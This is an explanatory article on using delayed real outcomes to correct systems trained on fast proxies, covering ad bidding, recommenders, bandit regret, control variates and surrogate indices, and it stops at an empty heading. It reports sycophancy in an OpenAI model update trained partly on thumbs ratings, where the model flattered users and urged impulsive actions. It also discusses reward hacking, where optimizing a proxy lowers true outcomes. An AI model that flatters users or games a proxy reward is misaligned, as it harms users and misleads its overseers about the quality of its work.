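# Using delayed real outcomes to correct systems trained on fast proxy signals

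## What does it mean to correct a fast signal with a slow outcome?

An *optimizer* is any system that adjusts its behaviour to raise a measured score. Many advertising bidders, film recommenders and language models work this way. The score has to arrive fast, because a system that makes millions of decisions a day can't wait three months for the result of each one. Its owners therefore use a *proxy signal*, a quickly available measure such as a click or a star rating, in place of the result they care about. The *true outcome* is the later result that the proxy stands for, as far as anyone can observe it. Correcting the fast signal with the slow outcome means collecting those later results as they arrive and using them to change what the optimizer does next.

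Advertising offers a clear example of the problem. Google's help pages for advertisers describe a company that makes custom boardroom tables. A visitor who clicks on the company's ad and leaves contact details in a form is called a *lead*. A salesperson follows up, and some leads eventually sign a contract. The company earns money only from the contracts, but Google's automatic bidding system records the form immediately and receives data about the contract only if the company reports it. Without that report, the system optimizes for as many form submissions as the budget allows. Google's *About qualified leads and converted leads* therefore separates leads that a sales team has vetted from leads that have completed a sale, so that an advertiser can have the system optimize for one of those instead of the total number of leads.

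A streaming service depends on subscriptions, so its slow outcome is whether members stay. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which analyses an experiment at Netflix, describes the company's recommender as optimizing engagement signals such as plays and thumbs as proxies for long-term retention. In *GenRec*, which describes a new Netflix ranker built on a language model, Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026) warn that training on raw viewing data might favour binge-watching over discovery, or titles that attract clicks now at the expense of retention. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019), which presents an earlier model of user satisfaction, uses the name "Chocolate" for items that draw a lot of engagement now but reduce it over time, and "Kale" for items that do the reverse.

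With a language model, the result may come long after the conversation ends. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit a job can press thumbs-up immediately, but whether the advice was any good depends on the following months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra training reward. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it after three days. OpenAI suspects that several changes, including the thumbs data, combined to cause this behaviour. Researchers sometimes measure the later result. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of the participants who discussed a personal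 matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice, yet the advice did not improve their well-being. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being right after the conversation and again two weeks later. A rating at the end of the chat could not have included the later answer. How to measure good guidance is also unsettled, and Anthropic still counted it among the open questions after a 2026 study of people asking its model Claude for personal guidance.

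### When an outcome counts as known

*Delay* is the time between an action and when its true outcome becomes known. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (Mann, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an online bookshop that wants to recommend ebooks customers will finish within 90 days of purchase. The shop has to wait up to 90 days for the true outcome, but after one day it can use the furthest page the customer has reached as a proxy. Mann and colleagues point out that the number of decisions made during the delay matters more than its length. In a week, a system can make millions of predictions about a popular new title without feedback on any of them.

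Sales happen on a less regular schedule. One buyer signs on day 3, another on day 40, and most people who click never buy. A record with no sale ten days after the click is therefore ambiguous. Statisticians call this *censoring*, meaning that nobody has seen the outcome yet but it may still occur. If a training program labels the record a failure and the sale happens on day 40, the program has learned from a *false negative*. A *mature label* is an outcome record old enough that nobody expects it to change.

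A sale settles the label as soon as it appears, but a missing sale remains ambiguous until the longest plausible delay has passed. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) estimates how quickly this uncertainty shrinks in a public log of about 16 million ad clicks from the advertising company Criteo, where delays run up to 30 days. Twelve hours after a click, the records contained a bit under half of the information about who would eventually buy, and at 30 days they contained nearly all of it. Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026) build this asymmetry into the training rule of *MTL-MHOL*, a method for predicting *conversions* (the actions, usually purchases, that an advertiser wants). They divide the waiting period into windows, count a window as a "no" only after it has fully elapsed, and settle every window at once when a sale comes in. Otherwise, they note, a model that updates continuously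 has to choose between fresh but incomplete labels and mature but stale ones. *TWICE* (2026) reviews a family of methods for this dilemma, including one that treats recent clicks without a sale as undecided.

Even a sale may not be a final outcome, because the customer can return the product. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) treats the refund as a second delayed event, with the delay measured from the purchase. Google suggests that some advertisers may want to wait 30 days before reporting an online sale, to exclude returns. The owner of the system therefore has to judge how long to wait before treating an outcome as mature.

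### Two keywords

Suppose the table maker spends $5,000 on each of two search keywords.

| | Leads | Sales | Cost per lead | Cost per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword A | 100 | 2 | $50 | $2,500 |
| Keyword B | 40 | 4 | $125 | $1,250 |

A wins on cost per lead and B wins on cost per sale, because 2% of A's leads buy and 10% of B's do.

An automatic bidder that trains on leads would move the money to A, because a dollar there brings in two and a half times as many leads as a dollar on B. If the rates hold as spending grows, putting the whole $10,000 on A brings in 200 leads and 4 sales, compared with 140 leads and 6 sales from the even split. Leads rise 43% and the average cost per lead falls from $71 to $50, but the company loses a third of its sales. A bidder that trains on sales would put everything on B and get 80 leads and 8 sales, which would look like a severe drop in performance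 to anyone watching the lead count.

This table alone doesn't justify moving a budget, because real keywords have a limited supply of cheap clicks and a gap of two sales against four could easily be luck. But if the rates are real, more lead data won't help, because it would only make the $50 and $125 figures more precise, and neither figure measures who buys.

### Goodhart's law as selection

A mediocre proxy does little harm until a person or system uses it to make choices. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

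That can sound like a remark about cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, show that the basic form needs no cheat. Write the proxy M as the goal plus an error:

M = G + error

If M is an inexact measure of G, picking the cases with the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for large error, since both raise M. The chosen cases will be better than average on the goal but predictably worse than their scores.

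The strength of the effect depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum and finds that the effect stays weak when the errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, huge errors are more common than huge successes, and among the highest proxy scores, a higher score goes with a worse result.

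*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the effect of selection with a small numerical example. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt. Two are common, each with a probability of 49%, and their true quality is 0.9 and 0.6. The third is rare, with a probability of 2% and a quality of 0.4. The reward score mixes true quality with a spurious feature that is strong in the rare answer. It gives the common answers 0.62 and 0.48, and the rare one 0.64. The score ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks fine on everyday output. Choosing the highest-scoring of four answers raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.84. Choosing the highest-scoring of a hundred lowers it to 0.47, because a sample that large usually includes the rare answer.

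A strong optimizer in effect gets many tries. The more keywords or phrasings it searches, the more likely it is to choose one where the proxy and the outcome differ. Among ten thousand keywords, the one with the cheapest leads may well attract people who fill in forms and never buy.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe other ways the link between signal and outcome can fail. Extreme scores may lie outside the range where anyone checked the link, the intervention itself may break it, or people with their own aims may game the signal. Immediate ratings of a language model's advice have a particular weakness, because the rater is forecasting how the advice will turn out and the advice influences that forecast. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on such ratings in a simulated shop, and the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their actual benefit fell.

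Checking a proxy against real outcomes once is not enough. If the proxy matched outcomes last year, it did so on the cases that last year's system picked. Once optimization leads the system to pick different cases, its owners need new outcomes from those cases.

### Where the late outcome can enter

A system trained on a fast proxy can use late outcomes in three ways: to label training data, to reweight or recalibrate the proxy, and to check changes before they go live.

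The most direct correction is to use the slow outcome as the training label. The table maker stores the ID that Google attaches to each ad click and, when a customer signs, sends it back with the date of the sale. The bidder can then train on sales, which in the example sends the money to B. The drawbacks are that the bidder has to wait for sales and has only 6 of them to learn from, instead of 140 leads. An advertiser can also count both events. Google's illustration values a lead at $10 and a sale at $500, which makes A's results worth $2,000 and B's $2,400. B scores higher whenever a sale is worth more than thirty leads.

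Reweighting keeps the fast signal but changes how much each instance of it counts. If past records show that B's leads buy five times as often as A's, the bidder can keep training on leads and count each B lead as five A leads. Li and colleagues do something similar at Netflix. They call true long-term metrics "noisy and delayed", so they use separate models, trained on historical data, to estimate how strongly a given piece of viewing is associated with later results, such as a member's return to the service. They then weight each training example accordingly. Full reinforcement learning showed additional gains in their preliminary experiments, but they didn't adopt it because of its training cost.

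Mann and colleagues recalibrate by splitting the prediction in two:

P(finishes the book) = sum over pages reached of P(finishes, given that page) × P(reaches that page on day one)

The model for the last term learns about each new book within a day. The model for the middle term must wait for the 90-day results, but what it learns applies to every book in the shop. In their analysis, the loss incurred while learning grows with the delay *plus* the number of books, whereas for a forecaster that ignores the proxy it can grow with the delay *times* the number of books. This analysis assumes that once the page reached is known, knowing which book it was doesn't help predict the 90-day result. On two real datasets the proxies were not always informative enough, and a version with a correction for individual items beat both the plain split and the forecaster without a proxy.

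A release check tests a new version without changing its training. The owner gives the new version to some users and the old version to the rest, waits, and compares the results (an A/B test). Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) described such tests, focused on member retention, in *The Netflix Recommender System*. Li and colleagues tested their new ranker on about 10% of Netflix traffic for four weeks and found gains on both short-term and long-term metrics. The core metric improved by 0.006%, a tiny gain but statistically significant at that scale.

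Such a check can fail if it relies on the same fast signals as the training. OpenAI ran A/B tests on its sycophantic update too, but they measured things like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. A fast check can also lead a reviewer to reject a better system. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports that, in a trial of show recommendations at Spotify, the new system raised 60-day active days per impression by 7% but led to slightly fewer discoveries of new shows, so a reviewer who looked only at discoveries would have rejected it.

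### "Outcome" in language-model training

Research on language models often uses "outcome-based reward" for a score that involves no delay. The outcome is usually the finished answer, as opposed to the reasoning steps before it, and a program checks it immediately, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against unit tests. Such a score is usually called a *verifiable reward*. Lambert and Calandra's *The Alignment Ceiling* lists code execution and unit tests among the computational substitutes for human judgement in RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) groups these automatic verifiers with human annotations and AI labels as sources for a proxy reward. A unit test may well be a better signal than a thumbs-up, and it needs no waiting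 period or allowance for censoring, but it is still a proxy because it can't measure the late outcome, which is whether the code holds up after six months of use.

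## How do delay, rarity and noise limit what outcomes can teach?

An owner who records every delayed outcome may still learn little. The first results can arrive only after thousands of similar decisions, successes can be too few to compare, and ordinary differences between people can hide the effect of a change. Waiting for more data helps with the last two problems but lengthens the delay.

### Delay

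Most of the theory of delay uses a model of repeated choice called the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine. In each round, a learner picks one of K options and sees only that option's result. The learner's *regret* is how much more the best single option would have earned over all the rounds than the learner did.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, compared two kinds of environment. In a *stochastic* environment every option has fixed odds, like a keyword whose leads always buy at the same rate. A late result is then as informative as a prompt one. The method keeps a queue of results for each option and feeds them to an ordinary learner as if they had just come in. When the learner asks for an option whose queue is empty, the system keeps choosing that option until a result arrives. Only these blind choices add to the regret:

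regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + sum over options of (gap × most results outstanding at once)

An option's gap is how much less it earns per round than the best option. Suppose a bidder makes 1,000 choices a day between two keywords and learns the result of each after 30 days. The worse keyword's gap is one sale per 1,000 choices. At most 30,000 results are outstanding at any time, so the delay loses the bidder at most 30 sales in total, whether it runs for one year or ten.

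In an *adversarial* environment the results may follow any pattern, as if an opponent had arranged them to mislead the learner. An old result can't stand in for a new one. With a delay of d rounds, Joulani and colleagues therefore run d + 1 copies of the learner in turn, so that each copy gets its last result before its next choice. The copies don't share what they learn, and each one starts from nothing. If regret without delay grows as c√T over T rounds, which is typical, the copies together have

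regret with delay ≤ (d + 1) × c√(T/(d + 1)) = √(d + 1) × c√T

For a delay of 30,000 rounds, the multiplier is 173.

That figure was too pessimistic when there are many options. Joulani and colleagues had no proof that a bandit learner must lose so much, and *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) describes how later work separated the effects of the delay and the number of options. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the worst-case regret with K options, T rounds and a delay of d rounds grows as √(KT) + √(dT). With 10,000 keywords and the same 30,000-round delay, that is only 2.7 times the figure without delay, but with two keywords it is still over 120 times. A few extremely late results do little damage because a learner can skip those rounds. In *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays* (2019), each skipped round adds at most about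 one round's loss to the bound.

An owner seldom knows which kind of environment a system is in. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that starts by assuming the odds are fixed, keeps checking that assumption, and switches to an adversarial method if the checks fail. Its regret is the best possible in both cases, up to logarithmic factors. The contrast from 2013 remains but is milder. Delay adds a fixed amount of regret when the odds are stable and an amount that keeps growing when they aren't.

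Real markets change over time, though usually not in ways designed to defeat the learner. A sale that arrives 40 days after the click reflects the market of 40 days ago. If a competitor has cut its prices since then, the label is correct but still misleads the bidder. In *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, Vernade, György and Mann (2020) consider the extreme case where the environment changes abruptly every D rounds and results also take D rounds, so every result is out of date when it arrives. Over T rounds, the learner incurs D rounds of regret after each of the T/D changes, for a total of T, which means it never learns anything.

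Early signals can help a system learn from delayed outcomes when only part of the chain from recommendation to outcome changes. Like Mann and colleagues in their bookshop example, Vernade and colleagues predict downloads and reading separately, but they allow a book's popularity to change. Their algorithm estimates the chance of a download from a recent window of data. It estimates the chance that a downloaded book is read from the whole delayed record, because they assume this chance is stable. The delay then adds to the regret bound once instead of after every change.

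However, the link from signal to outcome has to be stable. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023) prove in *Delayed Bandits* that if this link can shift arbitrarily, early signals do not improve the worst-case regret rate, which stays at √((K + d)T) for K options and a delay of d rounds, over T rounds in total. If the link is stable and there are S possible signals, the rate falls to √((K + min(S, d))T). With 100 options, 5 signals and a delay of 30,000 rounds, that is about 17 times lower. For recommenders, *Impatient Bandits* measures the benefit of such partial results with the Value of Progressive Feedback.

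### Rarity

The table maker's two keywords brought in 2 and 4 sales in a month for the same money. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, divide it by the amount of random variation to expect. A count of rare, independent events typically varies by about its square root, so for two counts a and b from equal spending:

z = (b − a)/√(a + b) = (4 − 2)/√6 ≈ 0.8

By convention, a difference is significant when z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, which happens 5% of the time by chance. The table maker's z is far from either threshold.

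If both keywords keep selling at these rates, the gap between them grows in proportion to time, while the random variation grows only with the square root of time. After six months the counts are 12 and 24, and z = 12/√36 = 2.0. But those are average counts, and a slightly smaller gap would not be statistically significant, so a six-month test has only about an even chance of detecting the difference. For an 80% chance the company needs nearly twelve months, and by then its oldest sales reflect the market as it was about a year earlier.

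Large advertisers have more sales, but they also spread them over more keywords, places and devices. A new keyword might have 20 leads and no sales. If its leads buy at B's rate of 10%, the chance of no sales among the first 20 is 12%. At A's rate of 2%, the chance is 67%. The lack of sales makes the keyword look worse, but a bidder that dropped every such keyword would drop some of its best ones. Models of conversion delay can estimate how many sales are still to come, but they can't make up for having few sales to learn from.

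Counting a more frequent event between the lead and the sale can help. Suppose a salesperson phones every lead within a few days and marks 10 of A's 100 leads and 24 of B's 40 as qualified. Then z = 14/√34 ≈ 2.4 after one month.

This test shows only that B brings in more qualified leads. If those leads bought less than 42% as often as A's, A would produce more sales and be the better keyword. In the example, 2 of A's 10 qualified leads bought (20%) and 4 of B's 24 did (17%). These rates are similar, but six sales are too few to compare them reliably. By counting qualified leads instead of sales, the company gets a faster result but has to assume that B's leads buy often enough, which only sales data can check. A surrogate index makes the same kind of substitution using several short-term measures at once.

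### Noise

Some outcomes are common but vary so much between people that a small effect disappears among them. A widely used rule gives the number of people that an A/B test needs in each group:

n = 16 × variance / effect²

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. The 1.96 is the usual significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size.

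Suppose 90% of a streaming service's members stay each month and a better recommender would raise that to 90.1%. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 here, so

n = 16 × 0.09 / 0.001² = 1,440,000

The test needs 1.4 million members in each group, and an effect half as large would need four times as many. Such small effects can still be worth finding, because a tenth of a percentage point is 100,000 people a month for a service with 100 million members.

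Running the test longer on the same people is a weak substitute for adding more people. If each day brought entirely new information, the margin of error would shrink with the square root of the number of days. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024), which averages over 500 experiments at YouTube, reports that it often shrinks much more slowly. This is probably because a person who watches a lot one week also watches a lot the next, so the extra days partly repeat the same information.

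Sales in dollars are much noisier than retention, because most people buy nothing in a given fortnight and a few buy a lot. The sample needed to detect an effect grows with (c/f)², where c is the standard deviation divided by the mean and f is the effect as a fraction of the mean (Unofficial Google Data Science, *Variance and significance in large-scale online services*, 2016). For 90% retention, c is one third. Lewis and Rao's *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013) reports that c is typically around 10 for individual sales at large retailers. Detecting the same percentage effect therefore takes about 900 times as many people for sales as for retention.

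Lewis and Rao analysed 25 randomised advertising experiments with large US retailers and financial firms, which together spent $2.8 million on the ads. Their representative retail campaign, based on median figures, costs $0.14 per person. The average person spends $7 at the shop during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75. At a profit margin of 50%, the ads have to raise sales by $0.28 per person to break even and by $0.35 to return 25% on their cost.

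With these figures, the rule above requires about 735,000 people per group to detect the $0.35 effect, which would show only that the ads did something. Distinguishing a 25% return from breaking even requires detecting a difference of $0.07, which takes about 18 million people per group.

The published version of *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) covers 25 real advertising experiments, most of which reached hundreds of thousands of people or more. Even at that size, the median confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide. Only three of the experiments could reliably have shown that a campaign with a 50% return was profitable. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to tell a 10% return from zero. A bidder that adjusted its spending after each such measurement would mostly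 be reacting to noise. The results may not carry over to small firms or new products, where an ad can change sales by a larger proportion.

Without a randomised control group, comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't mixes the ad's effect with the targeting, because advertisers aim ads at people who are already likely to buy. Lewis and Rao give the example of an ad that costs half a cent per person, where a sale earns $30. The ad pays for itself if it brings in one additional buyer per 6,000 people. If the people who saw it were already ten percentage points likelier to buy, the difference from targeting is 600 times the effect the advertiser wants to measure. A bidder that trains on recorded sales has the same problem, because the records don't separate out the *incremental effect*, the sales that would not have happened without the ad.

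### Combining many proxy values with few outcomes

A system's owner can combine many fast signals with a few delayed outcomes. Suppose a chatbot company has thumbs ratings for 10,000 conversations about personal problems. Three months later, it asks a random 400 of those users whether the advice helped, and 50% say yes. Of the 400, 75% had given a thumbs-up, compared with 70% of all 10,000, so the sample contains too many satisfied users. If users who gave a thumbs-up are 40 percentage points more likely to say later that the advice helped, the company should lower its estimate by 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, to 48%.

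Statisticians call a measure used in this way a *control variate*. Let X be the proxy, which the company has for all N cases, and Y the outcome, which it has for a random n of them. Then

estimate = mean of Y in the sample + λ × (mean of X in all cases − mean of X in the sample)

The two means of X have the same expected value, so the correction is zero on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, even if X is a poor measure of Y. The choice of λ affects only the estimate's precision.

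To find the best λ, let σ² be the variance of Y, s² the variance of X, and C their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Since the sample is part of the full set, the difference between the two means of X has a variance of s²(1/n − 1/N). Its covariance with the sample mean of Y is −C(1/n − 1/N). Together these give

variance = σ²/n − (1/n − 1/N)(2λC − λ²s²)

The last bracket is largest at λ = C/s², which is the slope of a regression of Y on X. It then equals C²/s², or ρ²σ², where ρ is the correlation between proxy and outcome. Substituting this gives

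variance = (σ²/n)(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Because ρ is squared, a weak proxy is worth much less than its correlation suggests. For 1,000 outcomes among 100,000 cases:

| Correlation ρ | Variance, compared with outcomes alone | What 1,000 outcomes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | about 5,050 |
| 0.7 | 51% | about 1,940 |
| 0.3 | 91% | about 1,100 |

A proxy whose correlation with the outcome is ρ = 0.7 nearly doubles the information each outcome provides. At ρ = 0.3, a hundred thousand proxy values add about as much information as a hundred more outcomes would.

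*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses a machine-learning model's predictions as X and needs no assumptions about how the model works. The original method fixed λ at 1, so inaccurate predictions could make the estimate less precise than using no predictions. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) removes that risk, at least in large samples, by estimating the best λ from the data. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning a study. When cases with predictions are plentiful, the number of outcomes needed falls by a fraction ρ², so a prediction with ρ² = 0.5 halves it.

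The savings can be small in practice. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) combined automatic scores with human judgements of summaries and answers to questions. For one question-answering system, the correlation between human judgement and ROUGE, a score based on word overlap with a reference answer, was only 0.31. The method cut the cost of evaluation by 7–13%. Noise in the human judgements was part of the reason. On some questions, judgements of a single summary varied as much as the summaries differed in quality. In those cases, even a perfect automatic score could only halve the cost.

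A different correlation matters for comparing two versions of a system. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the method to machine translation, with both systems translating the same texts. The share of human judgements saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the *differences* in human score and the *differences* in automatic score. A metric can be good at identifying texts that are hard for every system and still help little in choosing between two of them.

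*PPI++* assumes that the cases with outcomes and the cases without them come from the same distribution, and late outcomes often violate that assumption. The first sales to arrive come from quick buyers, and the people who answer a survey after three months may differ from those who ignore it. Waiting for mature labels removes the bias towards quick buyers, but the data are older by then. Rarity is also a problem, because six sales are too few to estimate λ well.

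### How optimization lowers the correlation

Selecting cases by their proxy scores also lowers ρ. Suppose proxy and outcome are jointly normal with ρ = 0.7, and a system keeps only the 10% of cases with the highest proxy scores. These cases have similar proxy scores, but their outcomes still vary a lot, so the correlation among them is only about 0.37. The proxy then reduces the number of outcomes needed by 14% instead of 49%, even though nobody has gamed it.

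Actively optimizing a proxy can do more damage than using it for selection. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true reward under some "base" behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base behaviour. In the paper's traffic example, higher average speed correlated with shorter commutes under normal driving, but a controller that optimized average speed achieved a lower true reward than typical human driving. Chaganty and colleagues cite a milder case from a summarisation contest, where developers tuned their systems until the ROUGE scores matched those of human-written summaries, but human judges saw hardly any improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses this by training against a set of plausible proxies that keep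 a minimum correlation with the true reward, so that the system can't exploit the flaws of a single one.

If the owner keeps collecting outcomes from the current system, a falling correlation mainly makes the estimate less precise. The best λ shrinks towards zero, and the estimate relies more on the outcomes. Reusing old outcomes is riskier. Suppose the chatbot company trains its model on thumbs ratings, the share of thumbs-up rises from 70% to 90%, and the company reuses its 40-point figure instead of running a new survey. Its estimate of how many people the advice helped would rise by 8 points, even if the new model's advice helped no more people than the old model's.

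## When can a short-term measure stand in for a long-term outcome?

Medical researchers faced this question before online platforms did. A trial that waits for patients to die or relapse can take years, so doctors often measure something earlier, such as tumour size, and call it a *surrogate endpoint*. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined when the substitution is valid. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Prentice's main criterion for this is that once you know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells you nothing more about the outcome. With W for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome:

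P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Tumour shrinkage can stand in for survival only if two patients whose tumours have shrunk by the same amount, one on a new drug and one on an old drug, have the same chance of survival.

A treatment can improve a short-term measure that correlates strongly with a long-term outcome and still make the outcome worse. After a heart attack, patients who have frequent extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats, and doctors expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1986. Researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs encainide and flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.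 The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but they could also provoke deadlier rhythm disturbances.

Checking a surrogate against Prentice's criterion is hard. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists four conditions to test. The treatment must improve both the outcome and the surrogate, the two must correlate, and the treatment's effect on the outcome must lose statistical significance after adjustment for the surrogate. A small trial can pass the last condition because it has too few patients to detect a remaining effect. The test also requires data on the true outcome, so it can't save time on the treatment being tested. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's standard very high and probably unrealistic.

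### The surrogate paradox

Suppose a streaming service tests a feature that starts the next episode automatically. In its past records, retention is 2 percentage points higher for each extra hour that members watch per week. The feature adds an hour of weekly viewing, so the service expects retention to rise by 2 points.

However, most of that 2-point difference comes from free time. People with free evenings watch more and also have more reason to keep subscribing. The extra hour itself raises retention by only 0.5 points, but the feature annoys enough members to lower retention by 1 point.

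| | Change in retention |
|---|---|
| Forecast from past records | +2.0 points |
| Actual effect of the extra viewing | +0.5 points |
| Actual effect of the annoyance | −1.0 point |
| Total actual effect | −0.5 points |

Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a measure associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. As in CAST, part of the harm does not act through the surrogate. The service could capture some of that harm by also counting how many members switch the feature off.

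That count wouldn't correct for free time, which is a *confounder* because it affects both the surrogate and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that confounding can invalidate a surrogate even when the treatment's whole effect passes through it. If extra viewing slightly lowered retention, past records could still show a positive relationship between the two. The forecast would then have the wrong sign, even if the feature didn't annoy anyone.

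### The surrogate index

A *surrogate index* is a prediction of a long-term outcome from several short-term measures. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Surrogate Index* how to use one to estimate a treatment's effect on the long-term outcome before that outcome is known. The method combines two datasets, neither of which is sufficient alone.

| | Treatment | Short-term measures | Background characteristics | Long-term outcome |
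|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | known | known | known | not yet known |
| Historical records | not needed | known | known | known |

The estimate takes three steps:

1. In the historical records, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term measures and background characteristics.
2. Use the model to predict the outcome of every person in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average in the treatment group.

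If the model is linear, this is the same as multiplying the treatment's effect on each short-term measure by that measure's weight in the model and adding up the results. Athey and colleagues use the example of class size. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the historical records, each extra maths point is associated with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra reading point with one 0.25 points higher. The estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5 percentage points. Here the predictions are used only to evaluate an experiment, although recommender systems can also train on such predictions.

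With random assignment, the difference in step 3 is a valid estimate of the effect on the *index*, but treating it as an estimate of the effect on the outcome requires further assumptions.

One assumption is that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. Smaller classes may violate this by also improving social skills that test scores don't measure. Using several measures helps, as Athey and colleagues show with an online ad. If the historical ads were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait ad gets clicks without creating any interest, so an index based on clicks alone would overrate it. Adding the time each visitor spends on the site would probably reduce the error. A permanent product change is harder because it keeps affecting people after the short-term measurements end.

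The method also assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both the short-term measures and the outcome. For a streaming service, customers' free time influences both, which breaks this assumption. A company's own decisions can also break it. If a sales team gives extra support to customers who start well, part of their later revenue comes from that support, but the model attributes it to the good start. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) shows that an index built on such records tends to exaggerate the effect of a new treatment.

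Finally, the relation between the short-term measures and the outcome has to be the same in both datasets. A World Bank blog post gives the example of a job-training trial in Guatemala that uses Mexican social security records to predict long-term employment. The relation can also change because a company starts to exploit it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If a team sends every user a notification on day 7, activity that day will rise, but the old relation will be of little use for predicting activity on day 60. This is another example of Goodhart's law, and an automatic optimizer could find the same trick without anyone intending it.

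Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions can't be tested with the two datasets alone. To test the method, they used a trial in Riverside, California, whose long-term result was already known. The trial, which began in the late 1980s, randomly assigned 5,445 welfare recipients to a job-assistance programme or a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set that result aside and built an index from the records of 13,725 people at three other Californian sites.

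| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After 18 months, the index was close to the nine-year result, while the average effect up to that point was nearly twice as large because the programme's early benefit later faded. But an analyst who stopped after nine months would have underestimated the effect by a third. Without the nine-year data, the analyst could not have known that 18 months was enough.

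With the full data, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. At six quarters they found no sign of an effect that bypassed the short-term measures. The relation between these measures and later employment differed significantly between Riverside and the other sites, but the estimate was still accurate. Without the assumption that the whole effect passed through the six quarters of measurements, the data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise, so much of the method's apparent precision comes from that assumption.

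Surrogate estimates were less accurate in a broader test. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) compared them with the actual results of nine long-running trials in development economics. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and Bernard and colleagues suspect that missing surrogates were part of the reason. The bias was not noticeably smaller when the model predicted the historical outcomes better, so a good fit to past records is weak evidence that an index will estimate effects well.

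The index's standard errors were about half the size of those from the real outcomes. This can happen because the index ignores variation in the outcome that the short-term measures don't predict. The smaller standard errors can therefore give false confidence. If the measures predicted nothing, everyone would get the same forecast, and the estimated effect would be exactly zero with no apparent uncertainty.

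### Correlation across users and across experiments

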